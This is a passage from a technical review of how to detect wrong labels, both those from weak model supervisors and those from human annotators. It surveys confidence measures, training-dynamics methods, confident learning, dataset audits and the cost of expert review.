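Lack of transfer is only part of the problem. When the researchers trained P(IK) directly on each hard dataset, the AUC rose to 0.73 on WinoGrande and 0.69 on GSM8K, still well below what the same procedure achieved on the easier datasets. The subject changed along with the difficulty, so the drop on GSM8K may be due more to the move from science to maths than to the harder questions.

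Training P(IK) on a hard dataset and using it on an easy one didn't work especially well either. With P(IK) trained on WinoGrande, the full relabelling method produced a student that scored 89.8% on SciQ, compared with 90.6% when P(IK) was trained on ARC and 89.9% without any P(IK) training. Training the student to predict when it is right about WinoGrande apparently didn't help it choose between labels for science questions.

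Gulati and Wunder (2026) kept the subject closer to constant in *Auditing the Judge*. They asked three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to judge their own maths answers, and trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to predict which answers were right. When the classifier was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, or the reverse, its AUC was between 0.04 and 0.27 lower than when it was trained on the target dataset. The models' numerical precision and the permitted answer length also differed between the two datasets, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

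The models' own probability that an answer was right, which needs no labelled examples, held up much better:

| | Wrong answers, GSM8K | Wrong answers, MATH | AUC, GSM8K | AUC, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6% | 18% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Error rates roughly tripled, but the ranking was almost as good. This is evidence that a model's confidence can stay informative when the task gets hard. But MATH contains both easy and hard problems, and a model can get a good AUC just by being less confident on the hard ones.

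### Restoring the questions a supervisor could not answer

Filtering out labels that the supervisor is unsure about removes hard questions, which the student may need. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to put those questions back with better answers. Their method has two stages:

1. The supervisor answers each maths question ten times. If its most common answer appears often enough, say in seven of the ten, the question stays in the training set with that answer. The student trains on the questions that remain.
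2. The trained student answers the discarded questions repeatedly. Questions on which it is consistent go back into the training set with its answers, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on everything.

The first-stage filter changed the mix of questions in the dataset. On MATH, whose problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, stricter cut-offs reduced the average level from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%. With Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B, the student scored 34.4% on MATH at a cut-off of 70%. Keeping only questions on which all ten answers agreed should have left the most accurate labels, but the student then scored 22.6%, the lowest score at any cut-off and below the supervisor's 23.8%.

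The second stage relies on the student being right about questions too hard for its supervisor. Shi and colleagues do not report how many of the restored answers were right, although both of their maths datasets have answer keys and they checked the first-stage labels against ground truth.

There is some indirect evidence from GSM8K results. Putting back all of the Llama student's answers, consistent or not, lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points at three first-stage cut-offs and left it unchanged at the fourth. Putting back only the consistent answers raised accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points. The consistent answers were therefore probably right more often than the inconsistent ones, but we can't tell from these results how often they were right.

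The gains were also less regular than the headline results suggest, because those use the best pair of cut-offs for each dataset. This table counts every pair that the researchers tried, comparing the student's accuracy before and after the second stage:

| Models and dataset | Pairs of cut-offs | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 15 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 16 | 12 |
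| DeepSeek, MATH | 13 | 8 |

For Llama 3 on the harder dataset, restoring questions usually made the student worse. The best pair raised accuracy from 34.4% to 35.2%, a gain of four problems on a 500-problem test. Results on such a small test are very noisy. On the full 5,000 problems, nine of ten DeepSeek pairs improved, so the second stage may well help on hard questions, but less reliably than on GSM8K.

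Even a reliable improvement would not show that the restored answers were right. The best Llama student beat the same model trained on correct answers, which scored 33.2%. As with the chess students that beat the answer key, something other than label accuracy must have contributed, such as the way the reasoning was set out in the generated solutions. Grading the restored answers would be a much better test, particularly if the researchers graded each difficulty level separately.

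### Telling mistakes from difficulty by how a model learns them

A single low probability for a label could mean that the label is wrong or that the item is difficult. Several methods try to distinguish the two by tracking the probability through training. They depend on neural networks' tendency to learn correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones, which *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) describes as well established.

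*Dataset cartography* records the probability that the model gives to an item's label after each epoch, then takes the mean and standard deviation. Items with a high mean and little variation are easy, items with large variation are ambiguous, and items whose probability stays low are hard to learn. Wrong labels should tend to fall in the hard-to-learn group.

*Area under the margin* uses the model's raw scores instead. The margin is the score of the given label minus the highest score of any other label, and the method averages it over training. A strongly negative average means the model kept scoring another label higher. With two classes, the margin is the log-odds of the given label.

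The invented trajectories below show what both rules do with four items over five epochs.

| Item | Probability of the given label | Mean | Standard deviation | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, label right | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| Difficult, label right | 0.40, 0.25, 0.60, 0.45, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.0 |
| Isolated mistake | 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.07 | −1.7 |
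| Mistake that fits a pattern | 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 1.7 |

Both rules pick out isolated mistakes and leave difficult items in the middle. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Throughout training, their predictions usually matched the labels of easy, correctly labelled images, matched those of hard images some of the time, and persistently disagreed with wrong labels. Entropy alone was not enough to tell hard images from mislabelled ones. For example, a harmless mole wrongly labelled as melanoma and a difficult mole with the right label could both produce high-entropy predictions.

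How long training lasts also matters. In *Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022), mislabelled items had a lower mean probability than clean items, as cartography would predict, but their probabilities also varied more, especially in the second half of training. This can happen when a network starts to memorise wrong labels. If the isolated mistake in the table had two more epochs at 0.50 and 0.90, its standard deviation would rise from 0.07 to 0.27, and cartography would probably class it as ambiguous. The study deals with this by training a second model on whole trajectories instead of choosing a summary by hand.

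*Second-split forgetting* trains the model on half of the data until it has fitted all the labels, including the wrong ones. It then continues training on the other half and records how soon the model stops giving each original item its label. Suppose the model gives the labels of three items a probability of 0.95 at the switch. After one epoch on the new half, a mislabelled item might be down to 0.40. A correctly labelled but rare item might take eight epochs to fall below 0.50, and a complex one might never do so. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* reports that, in its experiments, models forgot mislabelled items first, rare ones slowly and complex ones not at all. Second-split forgetting is the only one of these methods that tries to separate rare items from mislabelled ones, which the other two can easily confuse.

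A weak supervisor's real mistakes are harder to detect this way than random ones, because many of them follow a pattern. The last row of the table looks like an easy item with a correct label. A second split would probably not help, because the same supervisor labelled both halves and further training would reinforce the pattern. Good results with randomly flipped labels are therefore weak evidence that any of these methods would find a supervisor's misconceptions.

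### Confidence when difficulty is held constant

A model can have a high AUC because it is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones. That kind of confidence doesn't help much in deciding whether the model or the supervisor is right about a hard question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions that a model answers ten times each. The model gets the first right nine times and the second right once. If every answer to the first question has a confidence of 1 and every answer to the second has a confidence of 0, the AUC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

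They then measured both abilities in five open models, using competition maths and graduate-level science questions. The confidence scores came from the probabilities of the words the models generated. For every model and every score, confidence was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. GPT-OSS-20B was close to chance at the second task. These results suggest that a good part of the usual AUC comes from recognising difficulty. They don't directly measure performance within a band of hard items, because such a band contains many different questions.

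*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) comes closer by comparing only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores. Across nine benchmarks and four models, the confidence that models stated in words had an average AUC of 0.74 under this restriction, so confidence carries information beyond difficulty. The AUC was slightly higher, at 0.78, on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Adding information from the model's record of earlier attempts raised the overall average from 0.74 to 0.79.

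Results by subject are consistent with this. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall AUC, at 0.81. Within a given model, the AUC for a subject area was essentially unrelated to accuracy in that area (correlation 0.01), which means confidence wasn't automatically less informative where accuracy was lower. But half of the model-area combinations had 20 errors or fewer, so the individual AUCs are rough.

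Newer models make this harder to measure on ordinary exams. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) could not estimate an AUC for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna on one set of specialist exam questions because the models made too few mistakes. On a broader set of medical questions, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) found an AUC of 0.895 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Only 26 of the 979 answers to which that model gave a probability of at least 0.90 were wrong.

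Whether the model's 2.7% error rate is low enough to overrule a weak supervisor depends on the supervisor's accuracy on the same questions. If their errors are independent, the model would be right in about 80% of its disagreements with a supervisor that is 90% accurate, but in only slightly more than half of its disagreements with one that is 97% accurate.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures confidence separately on items where a model disagrees with a weak label. Holding difficulty constant isn't enough, because a good AUC can come entirely from the items on which the two agree. Take 1,000 invented hard items, half with high student confidence and half with low:

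| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 375 | 200 |
| Only the supervisor wrong | 50 | 75 |
| Only the student wrong | 50 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 150 |

The student is right on 85% of the items where it is confident and 55% of the others, so its confidence predicts its correctness with an AUC of 0.68. But when it disagrees with the supervisor, it is right exactly half the time at either confidence level, so the AUC on those items is 0.5. Its confidence indicates which items are easier for both models, but not which model is right when they disagree.

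To test whether real students behave like this, experimenters would need a dataset with reliable correct answers. For each item, they would collect the supervisor's label, along with the student's answer and confidence from a training run that excluded that item. They would also need a difficulty rating that doesn't come from the supervisor or the student, such as human ratings or the accuracy of several other models. Using the student's confidence to define difficulty would make the result circular.

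The experimenters would then divide the items by difficulty, student confidence and whether the two models agree, and report both models' accuracy in every group. On a two-class task, one model's accuracy in a group determines the other's. With more classes, they would also need to report how often both models are wrong when they disagree.

Confident disputes on hard items are the most useful group, but there are probably few of them. If they made up only 2% of hard items, it would take 5,000 hard items to find a hundred, which is enough for a rough estimate of the share of wrong labels. Most of the other data already exist, since anyone who has run a weak-to-strong experiment has the labels, the student's predictions and the ground truth.

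It would also help to know why each disputed item is hard. Having several experts independently answer a sample of these items would show where the correct answer is in doubt, and counting similar items in the training data would identify rare ones. Without these checks, a low share of wrong labels among hard disputes could mean either that the student is overconfident on unusual items or that many of the questions have no clear answer. More training examples could help with the unusual items but would not settle a question on which experts disagree.

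## Audits of labels written by people

Researchers have also used models to find suspicious labels in datasets labelled by people, and then had people check those labels. These audits measure how often the label is wrong when a model disagrees with it, which most weak-to-strong experiments don't measure. They also cover the mistakes of human labellers, for whom the small supervisor models were stand-ins.

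### Confident learning on ten film reviews

Many of these audits use *confident learning*. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), who set it out in *Confident Learning*, need only the labels and a model's held-out predictions, which come from a model that did not train on the items it is predicting. Here are ten invented film reviews:

| Review | Label | Probability of "positive" | Probability of the given label |
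|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | positive | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | positive | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | positive | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | positive | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | negative | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 7 | negative | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 8 | negative | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 9 | negative | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | negative | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The method works as follows:

1. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average of the last column over the items with that label. This gives 0.72 for "positive" and 0.60 for "negative".
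2. Assign each item to the class whose threshold its probability reaches, or to the more probable class if it reaches both. Reviews 1–4 and 10 go to "positive", and reviews 5–8 go to "negative". Review 9 reaches neither threshold, so it drops out of the count.
3. Count the suspected swaps. One review with a positive label looks negative, and one with a negative label looks positive.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of labels in each class. Step 2 placed only four of the five reviews with negative labels, so the one swap there becomes 1.25. The estimated number of wrong labels is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, or 22.5% of the dataset.
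5. Rank the items by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, and flag that many from the bottom. Review 5 is lowest at −0.80, followed by review 10 at −0.60, so the method flags these two.

Flagging every disagreement would also have included review 9. Confident learning leaves it out because the model's confidence on positive reviews is usually well above 0.60. The separate thresholds for each class adjust for a model that is more confident about one class than another.

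Northcutt and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the true class. Under this assumption, every truly negative review is equally likely to be labeled positive, whether it is blunt or sarcastic. They defend the assumption by noting that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. That is a good reason to think that errors depend on the class, but not that they depend only on the class, since a blurred image of a leopard is surely easier to mislabel than a clear one.

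As in the experiments with weak supervisors, random mistakes stand out in a model's held-out predictions, but systematic ones may not. If labellers mistake sarcasm for praise nearly every time, a model trained on their labels will learn the same mistake and give the wrong labels a high probability.

### Checking the flags by hand

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used datasets. For each flagged item, five crowd workers chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. The given label counted as wrong unless at least three of the five supported it.

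On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The results for eight of the ten show how much this varied:

| Dataset | Flags checked | Labels found wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
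| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Many of the labels found wrong had no obvious replacement. For 552 of the 725 found on IMDB, the workers reached no majority for any answer. They agreed on the opposite label in only 173 cases, or 13% of all flagged reviews. On ImageNet, they preferred the model's label for 26% of flagged photographs and thought that both labels applied to another 11%. Replacing every flagged label with the model's answer would therefore have worked much worse than the precision figures suggest.

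Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, also found that some workers under this procedure spent unreasonably little time on the text, and had the IMDB and Amazon flags checked again under stricter controls. Agreement between workers rose sharply. Precision fell from 55% to 41% on IMDB and from 73% to 51% on Amazon, so careless checking had overstated the number of errors. The number of flags with a clear replacement label rose from 173 to 183 on IMDB and from 302 to 357 on Amazon, so careless checking had also hidden some of the clearest errors.

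In the 2021 audit, larger image classifiers did worse than smaller ones on test items whose labels the workers had corrected, matching the original wrong labels more often and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues think the larger models had learned more of the systematic errors in the labels. By contrast, when Burns and colleagues used small models as supervisors, larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. The comparison is loose, because these students had already learned a lot from pretraining, while standard image classifiers learn mostly from the human labels. Still, the difference fits Burns and colleagues' concern that human mistakes may be easier for models to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

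### Ranking labels by loss

Chong and colleagues use a simpler method than confident learning. They fine-tune a pretrained language model on the training set, then compute its loss on each held-out item:

loss = −log(probability of the given label)

A label with a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9. Checkers start with the labels that have the highest losses. A second version averages the probabilities of three fine-tuned models before computing the loss.

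The researchers score a ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. As a checker works down the list, recall rises and precision usually falls, and the area summarises both. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of labels that are wrong. The table compares confident learning with the three-model version:

| Dataset | Where the wrong labels come from | Confident learning | Language-model loss |
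|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Original dataset | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Amazon Reviews | Original dataset | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Recon (legal documents) | Non-expert labellers | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | Dissenting labellers, 5% of labels | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| TweetNLP (parts of speech) | Dissenting workers, 5% of labels | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP (parts of speech) | Crowd majority, 20% of labels | 0.41 | 0.48 |

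On the first three datasets, the gain is between 9 and 36 percentage points, which means an expert spends much less time checking labels that are correct. Among the 1,310 IMDB reviews ranked highest by loss, 69% of the labels were wrong, compared with 41% of the 1,310 that confident learning flagged.

But this mostly compares models, because the confident-learning results come from much weaker text classifiers without the same kind of pretraining. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the three language models' predictions, the scores on the last four rows hardly changed. They also compared 13 language models on the part-of-speech data with 5% wrong labels and found that models with lower loss on the task were better at finding errors. This is encouraging for using a strong model, at least with errors of that kind.

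The last two rows of the table show how much the kind of error matters. TweetNLP has part-of-speech tags from experts and a second set from crowd workers, so the researchers could insert real human mistakes and know where they were. Randomly flipped labels had distinctively high losses, but the human mistakes had lower, more varied losses that overlapped with those of correct labels.

Errors made by the crowd's majority were the hardest to find. Although there were four times as many of them, the language models' score fell from 0.68 to 0.48, and their lead over the weaker classifier shrank from 38 points to 7. A model trained on the crowd's tags also learned some of the crowd's mistakes. It was 89.3% accurate when scored against those tags, but only 82.0% against the experts' tags.

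### Models that have not trained on the labels

One way to keep a model from learning the labellers' mistakes is to use a language model that has not trained on their labels. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took this approach with four datasets labelled for whether one text is factually consistent with another. They gave 160 items from each to GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, using four prompts per model. They averaged the resulting probabilities to get an answer and a confidence. Whenever that answer differed from the human label, two experts judged the item without seeing the answer or the label.

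The published rates are enough to calculate the precision of flagging every disagreement:

| Dataset | Models disagree with the label | Label is wrong | Precision of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Precision was below 50% on three of the four datasets, so accepting the models' answer in every dispute would have made those labels worse.

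The more confident the models were, the more often the labels they disagreed with were wrong. When confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of those labels were wrong.

It also shows that taking the confidence literally can be misleading. At that level, the models assigned the human label less than a 5% chance of being right, but if just over two-thirds of those labels were wrong, almost a third were right. Part of the gap may be overconfidence, and part may be the drop in accuracy that even a calibrated model can show when it disagrees with the label. The flags would be very useful to an expert, but using them to relabel data automatically would be much riskier.

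Nahum and colleagues also tested automatic relabelling. They changed the labels that the combined models confidently disagreed with, then trained a smaller model on the result. This worked better than training on the original labels, and at high confidence it also worked better than removing the disputed items. Changing the same number of labels at random did not help. Relabelling based on confident disagreement can therefore improve a training set even when many of the individual changes are mistakes.

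The expert judgements have weaknesses. The experts were two of the researchers, and at first they agreed on only 76% of the items. Discussion raised this to 93%, but many of the disputed items were evidently hard for people too. The experts did not check labels that the models agreed with, so any error shared by the label and the models counted as correct. The models are also several generations old now, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

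A newer audit uses several models in a different way. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, examined BIRD, a benchmark in which each label is a database query meant to answer a question in ordinary English. They checked 200 random labels by hand and found that 68 (34%) were wrong. The benchmark's own team had released an expert revision in November 2025, but 47 of these errors remained in it.

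Four language models each wrote a query for every question, and the researchers ran these queries and compared the results with the official query's. Flagging a label when most of the models disagreed with it gave an F1 score of 0.890 on 298 hand-checked questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both must have been at least 80%. A more elaborate system learned which model to trust for which kind of query and also used signals such as whether a "how many" question led to a count. Its F1 score was 0.919, so its precision and recall were at least 85%.

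These results are much better than those for factual consistency, but the conditions were also easier. A third or more of BIRD's labels are wrong, and the 298 questions include some that the benchmark's team had already corrected, so there were many errors to find. In a cleaner dataset, a larger share of the same system's flags would be false alarms, even if it were just as good at recognising right and wrong labels.

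Agreement among several models is also weaker evidence than it looks. As an illustration, Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models were each right 65% of the time and made independent errors, all four would be wrong at most 1.5% of the time. Hossain and colleagues measured correlated errors, which suggests the real figure would be higher.

Even experts may not settle how many labels are wrong. Other audits of different parts of BIRD, using different methods and definitions of an error, have reported error rates from 7% to 53%. A query that answers one reasonable reading of an ambiguous question may be marked correct in one audit and wrong in another, so the measured precision of the flags can change even if the models' answers stay the same.

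### Repeated failure as a flag

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that used a model's failures to choose what to check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, which serve as the label. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark.

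OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team verified any issue that they raised. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that were too narrow. One problem required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared in the tests but not in the description, so correct solutions with a different name failed.
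- 18.8% had tests that were too wide. In one case, the description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% is the precision of using repeated failure as a flag. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, so at least about 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. The engineers did not review the other 362 problems, so the recall is unknown. The audit found about 69% of the flawed problems if 10% of those 362 are flawed, but only about 36% if 40% are.

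Some kinds of flaw would be very hard to find this way. If a test is too lenient and accepts wrong solutions, a model will tend to pass it, so the problem won't stand out. A model can also pass an unfair test because it has seen the answer before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned release notes that revealed a parameter required by the tests but not by the description. An audit based on such a model's failures would miss flaws that an audit with a less contaminated model would find.

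Failure is also a cruder signal than confident disagreement, because a model that fails 64 times may have written the same sensible solution every time or 64 different bad ones. OpenAI did not report o3's confidence, so the audit doesn't show whether confidence would have separated flawed tests from problems that were too difficult.

### An audit that checked every label

To measure recall, someone has to check the labels a model accepts as well as the ones it flags as wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of all 400,000 labels in a standard dataset of scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years checking whether each page belonged to its assigned category, such as letter, memo or invoice. The project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about.

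About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In roughly half of those cases, none of the 16 categories fitted the page. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. The mistakes were highly systematic. Of the pages labelled as letters that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, and the same confusions recurred in the training, validation and test sets. The original release had not defined its categories.

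Larson and Leach then tested confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using eleven classifiers trained on the original labels. The reviewers had found 11.8% of the test pages' labels wrong or uncertain, and both count as errors in the precision and recall figures below.

| | Lowest of the 11 models | Highest of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of wrong labels | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Precision of flags | 40% | 57% |
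| Recall of flags | 10.5% | 23% |

The precision is similar to the 51% average in the 2021 audit. If the reviewers had checked only the flagged pages, as most audits do, confident learning would have seemed to work about as well as usual. The full review shows that confident learning missed at least three-quarters of the wrong labels with every model.

Flagging every disagreement, regardless of confidence, found more of the wrong labels, with a recall of 24% to 38% and a precision of 38% to 53%. But it still missed most of them, because the models predicted the same labels. The models had learned to classify many memos as letters, so they gave "letter" a high probability on those pages too. Among pages labelled as letters, confident learning had a precision of 69% but a recall of only 12%.

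For example, the test set includes 54 placeholder pages saying that the image is not available online. The reviewers decided that these pages fit no category, but 43 of them are labeled "advertisement" and the other 11 have different wrong labels. All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for all 54 pages. The predictions therefore match 43 of the wrong labels and would replace the other 11 with another wrong label.

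The most accurate classifier, LayoutLMv3, had the highest precision but the lowest recall, which seems to contradict Chong and colleagues' finding that better models find more errors. Much of the difference between models comes from how many pages confident learning flagged with each one. LayoutLMv3 agreed with the labels more often, so confident learning estimated that few were wrong and flagged only 2.2% of pages. Larson and Leach also ranked all the pages and inspected the 4,719 most suspicious, the same number as there were wrong labels. Of the pages selected using LayoutLMv3, 39% had wrong labels. The figures for all eleven models were between 34.5% and 40%, so LayoutLMv3's greater accuracy gave it no clear advantage in ranking.

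That ranking still helps someone choose pages to check, since only 11.8% of the labels in a random selection would be wrong. Larson and Leach expect methods that rank by loss to have the same weakness as confident learning, because those methods also train on the labels they check. They did not test a loss ranking from a fine-tuned language model, but the results on the crowd's part-of-speech tags support their expectation.

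A strong model that had never trained on these labels might have avoided the problem. But nobody had published definitions of the categories until the audit, so the model would have had to use its own distinction between letters and memos, and some of its disagreements with the labels would have come from that difference in definitions. A good test would be to give the model the written definitions and compare its answers with the completed review, since the review makes it possible to measure both precision and recall.

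A random sample estimates the total number of errors much better than the models' flags did. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues checked 1,000 training pages from each category. Excluding pages that fit more than one category, they estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, while the full review of the same training set found 9.0%. The sample covered only 5% of the training pages, but unlike the flags, it included labels that a model would have accepted.

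## Choosing which labels an expert checks

A method can be good at finding wrong labels and still waste an expert's time. Suppose a student confidently disagrees with 100 weak labels and is right about 98 of them. An expert who checks all 100 will find the 98 wrong labels, but adopting the student's answers would have fixed those without an expert. Checking all 100 improves on this only by keeping the two correct labels that the student would have replaced with wrong ones.

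To decide whether a review is worth its price, let *q* be the chance that the student is right in a two-class dispute, *L* the cost of leaving a wrong label in the dataset and *c* the cost of a review. Keeping the weak label has an expected cost of Lq, because that label is wrong whenever the student is right. Adopting the student's answer has an expected cost of L(1 − q). Without a review we would choose the cheaper option, so a review by an infallible expert pays when

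L × min(q, 1 − q) > c

If a wrong label costs $10 and a review costs $1, a review is worth buying when q is between 0.1 and 0.9. When q is 0.95, adopting the student's answer has an expected cost of 50 cents, less than the price of a review. When q is 0.5, keeping the original label and adopting the student's answer each have an expected cost of $5, so a review saves $4 on average. A review that costs more than half as much as a wrong label is never worth buying.

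A label should therefore be replaced when the student confidently disagrees with it and that confidence is trustworthy, and sent to an expert when the student disagrees but is uncertain. But q, the fraction of disputes in which the student is right, can be far below the student's stated confidence even if the student is perfectly calibrated. An expert therefore has to check some disputes in a group to establish that the rest don't need checking.

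An expert may need to check as few as 29 randomly chosen disputes from a group. If the student is right in all of them, we can rule out a q of 0.9 or less at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 checks, we can still do so if the student is wrong in up to four.

The rule also assumes that the expert is always right. If the expert is wrong with probability e, then min(q, 1 − q) must exceed c/L + e, so a 5% error rate narrows the range in the example to between 0.15 and 0.85. Experts do miss errors, and SWE-bench Verified still contained flawed problems after three experts had reviewed each one. The rule treats L as constant, although a wrong label that belongs to a pattern does more harm in training than a random one. Finally, it ignores that reviewing one item improves the estimate of q for similar items.

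### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Suppose a supervisor assigns one of two classes to each of 10,000 items and gets 2,000 wrong. The student would get 1,000 of these 10,000 items wrong, including 600 that the supervisor also got wrong. They would therefore disagree on 1,800 items, with the supervisor wrong on 1,400 and the student wrong on 400. An expert who makes no mistakes has time to review 1,000 items.

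| What the expert checks | What happens to the other labels | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random labels | Keep the weak label | 1,800 |
| 1,000 random disputes | Keep the weak label | 1,222 |
| Nothing | Use the student's answer | 1,000 |
| 1,000 random disputes | Use the student's answer | 778 |

In the second row, 78% of the expert's checks find a wrong weak label, yet the resulting dataset is worse than using the student's answers with no expert at all. In the last row, the same 1,000 reviews remove only 222 errors because the student has already fixed the rest, but the resulting dataset is the cleanest of the four. This ranking depends on the student being more accurate than the weak supervisor. If their error counts were swapped, adopting the student's answers without review would increase the number of errors from 1,000 to 2,000.

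All 600 shared errors remain in every row except the first, where random checking catches about 60 of them. Reviewing all 1,800 disputed labels would still leave these 600, because they are among the 8,200 labels that the student and supervisor agree on. About 7% of those 8,200 labels are wrong, so checking 1,000 of them at random would fix about 73 errors, which makes disputes the better use of a small budget.

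Confidence can improve on a random choice of disputes. Suppose the student is confident in 1,000 of the disputes and right in 886 of them, and unsure in the other 800 and right in 514. The expert can start at either end:

| Disputes checked first | Wrong weak labels found | Errors left if other labels stay as they are | Errors left if the student's answers replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 886 | 1,114 | 886 |
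| Random | 778 | 1,222 | 778 |
| Unsure | 691 | 1,309 | 691 |

The second and fourth columns match only because the number of expert reviews equals the number of student errors. The expert finds the most wrong labels by first checking those the student disputes most confidently. This order gives the best results if labels change only after a review, but the worst if the student's answers are used for every label the expert doesn't review.

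### Two policies for the labels nobody reviews

Medical datasets are a natural case for changing labels only after a review. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2022), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank labels by

score = cross-entropy − entropy

With one label per item, the cross-entropy is the loss that Chong and colleagues rank by. Subtracting the entropy moves ambiguous items down the list. This is useful because annotators in this scheme keep labelling an item until one answer has a majority, and ambiguous items take many labels to get there.

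Suppose the model gives the current label a probability of 0.05. If it gives a second class 0.90 and a third class 0.05, the score is 2.60. If it splits the remaining 0.95 evenly between the other two classes, the score is 2.14. The current label is equally unlikely in both cases, but an expert should be able to correct it faster in the first.

With only two classes, the entropy term doesn't change the order of disputed labels. If q′ is the model's probability that the label is wrong, the score simplifies to q′ × log(q′ / (1 − q′)). When q′ is above one half, this score rises with q′, as the cross-entropy does. That probably explains why Bernhardt and colleagues saw less benefit from the entropy term on their two-class task and left it out of that simulation.

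Tests of the ranking used 10,000 small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and 26,684 chest X-rays with labels for signs of pneumonia. In the simulated review, new labels for the photographs came from the distribution of answers that people had given, and those for the X-rays came from a distribution based on how sure the radiologists were. To bring the share of correct labels to 90%, random selection needed 2.5 times as many new labels as a basic classifier's ranking on the photographs and 3 times as many on the X-rays. These reductions are useful, but 90% was a modest target, since 85% of the photograph labels and 87% of the X-ray labels were correct at the start.

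The pattern of errors mattered here too. In another test, where 40% of the labels were wrong and the budget covered a tenth of the dataset, 97.5% of the selected images had wrong labels when the errors were random, but only 86.8% did when the errors depended on the image. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that some consistent mistakes may remain undetected, and that random selection can be better when most labels are wrong. A false alarm does little harm under this policy, because the annotators can leave a correct label alone. When the model mistook lung nodules for signs of pneumonia, for example, a reviewer would have lost only some time.

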